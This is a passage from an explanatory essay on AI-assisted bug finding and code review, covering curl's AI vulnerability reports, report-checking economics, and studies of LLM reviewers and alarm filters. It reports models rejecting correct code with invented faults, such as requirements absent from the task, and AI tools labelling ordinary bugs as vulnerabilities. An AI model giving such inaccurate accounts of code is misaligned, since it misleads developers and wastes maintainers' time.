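| AISLE, August | 29 | 24 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The Mythos row covers only the findings that the model reported as confirmed vulnerabilities. The model also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). The June list, from Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, mixed issues of different severity, so the engineer may not have claimed that all 22 were vulnerabilities. AISLE's figures come from its own press release (AISLE, 2026), though Stenberg also calls the company's findings accurate.

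AISLE's success rate is probably due in part to its staff. Stenberg mentions the skilled people behind the tool, who presumably do some of the checking that curl's maintainers would otherwise have to do.

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). A day later he had 29 reports from AISLE. The failure of two strong tools to find more flaws was therefore poor evidence that curl had none left.

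The November search shows how much precision depends on what counts as a false alarm. OSS-Scanner is a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorts its 45 claimed vulnerabilities as follows:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong, and the change it proposed would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

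Precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for defects of any kind, which is close to the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Earlier in the year, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of these.

Part of that difference arises because curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. It would probably have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier. Many of the new findings require a combination of options that no real application is likely to use. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems nobody has ever run into, unlike those that users usually report.

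Even so, 41 of the 45 findings gave the maintainers something to fix, and 11 of the bugs were still waiting two weeks later.

### Cheap to send, expensive to check

The rule for setting the best criterion assumes that one person bears the consequences of both false alarms and misses. In a project like curl, the reporter decides whether to send a report, but the maintainers have to check it.

Suppose a finding has a probability P of being a real vulnerability. Sending it is worthwhile for the reporter if

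P × reward > cost of preparing the report

and checking it is worthwhile for the maintainers if

P × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose the reward is $500, a real flaw would cause $5,000 of harm, and checking a report takes five hours at $100 an hour. The maintainers would want to see only findings with at least a 10% chance of being real. A reporter who must do $100 worth of work on each report will send only those with at least a 20% chance, so the maintainers receive only reports worth checking. If AI cuts the preparation cost to $1, the reporter gains by sending anything above 0.2%. Findings between 0.2% and 10% then benefit the reporter, on average, at the maintainers' expense.

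Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Checking the findings at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

The maintainers can't skip the weak reports, because they have to investigate a report to learn how likely it is to be right. A long, detailed report used to be a sign of effort. Now nearly every report is long and detailed, and Stenberg says the better ones take more time to assess. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he also rejects the suggestion that curl ignore AI-written reports. All of the hundreds of reports that arrived in the preceding months involved AI to some extent, and some described real vulnerabilities, which are dangerous however they were found.

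Most of curl's measures change one of the terms in the two inequalities. Ending the bounty reduced the reward, though reporters still get public credit for a find. In its disclosure policy, curl asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, which takes them a few minutes and saves the maintainers some reading. Reports now often come with a program that reproduces the problem, which also makes them easier to check. But a reproduced bug may not be a vulnerability, and Stenberg thinks AI tools are bad at telling the two apart.

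Since 26 October, the curl project has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws, and he doesn't expect it to reduce the work per report. The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but a reporter whom curl turns away can appeal under the CVE catalogue's rules and have somebody else list the flaw.

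### Models that reject correct code

The reports to curl had passed at least one filter, since somebody chose to send them. That filter is missing when a model must give a verdict on every piece of code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models saw one solution at a time, with the task description, and couldn't run any code.

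The first of the three prompts asked only whether the code met the requirement, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no. The table gives results for HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks. A false alarm is a correct solution that the model rejected, and recall is the share of buggy solutions that it rejected.

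| Model | False alarms, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Recall, verdict only | Recall, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 91% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 93% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 83% | 94% |

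Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions. If one solution in a hundred had a bug, GPT-4o would raise about 27 false alarms for every bug it caught, and about 73 with the longest prompt.

All five models raised more false alarms on all three sets of tasks when asked for an explanation and a fix than when asked for a verdict alone. Asking for an explanation but no fix made GPT-4o and Llama reject much more correct code, while Mistral rejected less.

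The longest prompt mostly seems to have lowered the models' threshold for reporting a bug. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2.0 with either prompt for Gemini, fell slightly from 1.9 to 1.7 for Mistral, and rose a little from 2.6 to 2.9 for Claude.

Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so only the expectation of having to write an explanation could have affected the verdict. Their result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse reviewers, and a model that works through the code before answering might do better. The longest prompt also gave instructions only for code that failed, which may have led the models to expect failure.

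When the models explained why they had rejected correct code, 48% of the explanations claimed faulty logic, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% claimed an error at a boundary that the code handled correctly, and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The mistaken explanations are much like the nonexistent problems in CriticGPT's critiques, and a developer would have to work through the code to dismiss them.

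Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a brief task description can be read in more than one way. Most of the models are also old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones, including GPT-5.2, have had similar trouble with isolated functions.

Jin and Chen propose checking a model's complaint by running tests on both the original code and the model's corrected version. If the original passes, the complaint was probably wrong. This method resembles the proof requirement in DARPA's contest and, like it, is only as good as the tests.

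### Developers who start from an AI-written review

A false alarm takes time to check, and even a correct comment can do harm if it draws a reviewer's attention away from other defects. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long and contained 48 planted issues in total. About seven in ten of the issues, such as duplicated code, made the programs harder to maintain, and the rest were functional defects.

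A third of the reviews started from scratch and a third from a review by GPT-4. The last third started from a perfect review, which the researchers had written to cover every planted issue and presented as AI-generated.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
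| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had independently found half of the planted issues, the combined reviews should have covered about 71%. Instead, the combined reviews covered no more than developers found alone. Some overlap is natural because some issues are easier for everyone to find. But the developers also kept mostly to the lines GPT-4 had commented on, and Tufano and colleagues conclude that its review had biased their search.

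Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that people found without help 1.8, and those that GPT-4 added 1.6. Tufano and colleagues say that the AI review didn't help people find more high-severity issues, by which they mean the planted ones, many of which were maintainability problems. This finding is uncertain because there were so few reviews. The data are compatible with GPT-4's help lowering a 50% chance of finding a planted issue to about 33%, raising it to about 67%, or anything in between.

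None of the differences in time was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that AI reviews slow people down. It also doesn't suggest that they save time, even when every comment is correct. A developer who doesn't know the comments are correct still has to check each one.

The perfect review is arguably a better guide to the newest models, which find far more bugs than GPT-4 did. Developers kept nearly all of its comments, so a better AI review should lead to a better final review. The improvement would be smaller for defects the AI misses if people still look mainly at the code it flags. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI review only after they finish their own. Developers should then still search independently, though they wouldn't save any time.

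### Choosing what to leave out

A company that runs its own AI reviewer bears the consequences of both false alarms and misses, so it can choose the balance between them, as OpenAI did when it favoured precision for its Codex reviewer. Greater precision can increase the number of bugs the company fixes if it keeps developers reading the comments. If a reviewer catches 80% of bugs but developers read only half of its comments, they will see about 40% of the bugs. They would see 60% if they read every comment from a reviewer that catches 60%.

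Nearly half of the Codex reviewer's comments led to no change in the code. The author of a pull request has just written the code and can often dismiss a bad comment in a minute. The burden would be heavy if each comment took hours to assess, as a report to curl does.

Another approach is to keep a tool that raises many alarms and use a model to filter them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent scans every commit with a static analyser, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. A developer checks each alarm by hand, and a second person checks any the developer rejects. Five employees told the researchers that each check takes about ten minutes.

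The researchers collected 433 alarms about three types of bug, such as dividing by zero. People had judged 105 to be real bugs and 328 to be false alarms. A simple prompt worked badly as a filter. The best method used static analysis to list the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, then had a model work out whether they could all hold at once. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

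| Filter | Real bugs lost | False alarms removed | Alarms left to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 105 | 0 of 328 | 433 |
| Simple prompt, Claude Opus 4 | 18 | 85 | 330 |
| Path check, GPT-4o | 26 | 321 | 86 |
| Path check, DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 312 | 106 |
| Path check, Claude Opus 4 | 13 | 308 | 112 |

Running a model cost at most 12 cents per alarm, so almost all the cost of filtering comes from the real bugs it discards. With Claude Opus 4, the path check removes 321 alarms, which would have taken people 54 to 107 hours to check at 10 to 20 minutes each, but it loses 13 real bugs. That saves roughly four to eight hours of checking per lost bug, so the filter is worthwhile only if an average missed bug costs the company less than those hours of staff time.

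GPT-4o removes the largest share of false alarms, but it is a worse choice than Claude. It leaves 26 fewer alarms to check, and checking those 26 would take four to nine hours and find about 13 real bugs.

The filter would be somewhat less precise in daily use. Du and colleagues dropped many false alarms from their data because the records were incomplete, and estimate that more than 90% of all alarms are false. If exactly 90% were false, about 62% of the alarms that passed Claude's check would be real, compared with 83% in the test. The share of real bugs lost would stay at 12% if the dropped alarms were like the others.

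Du and colleagues suggest that the filter could replace at least one of the two rounds of checking. If it replaced only the second, a person would still look at every alarm, so the company would save less time but miss fewer bugs.
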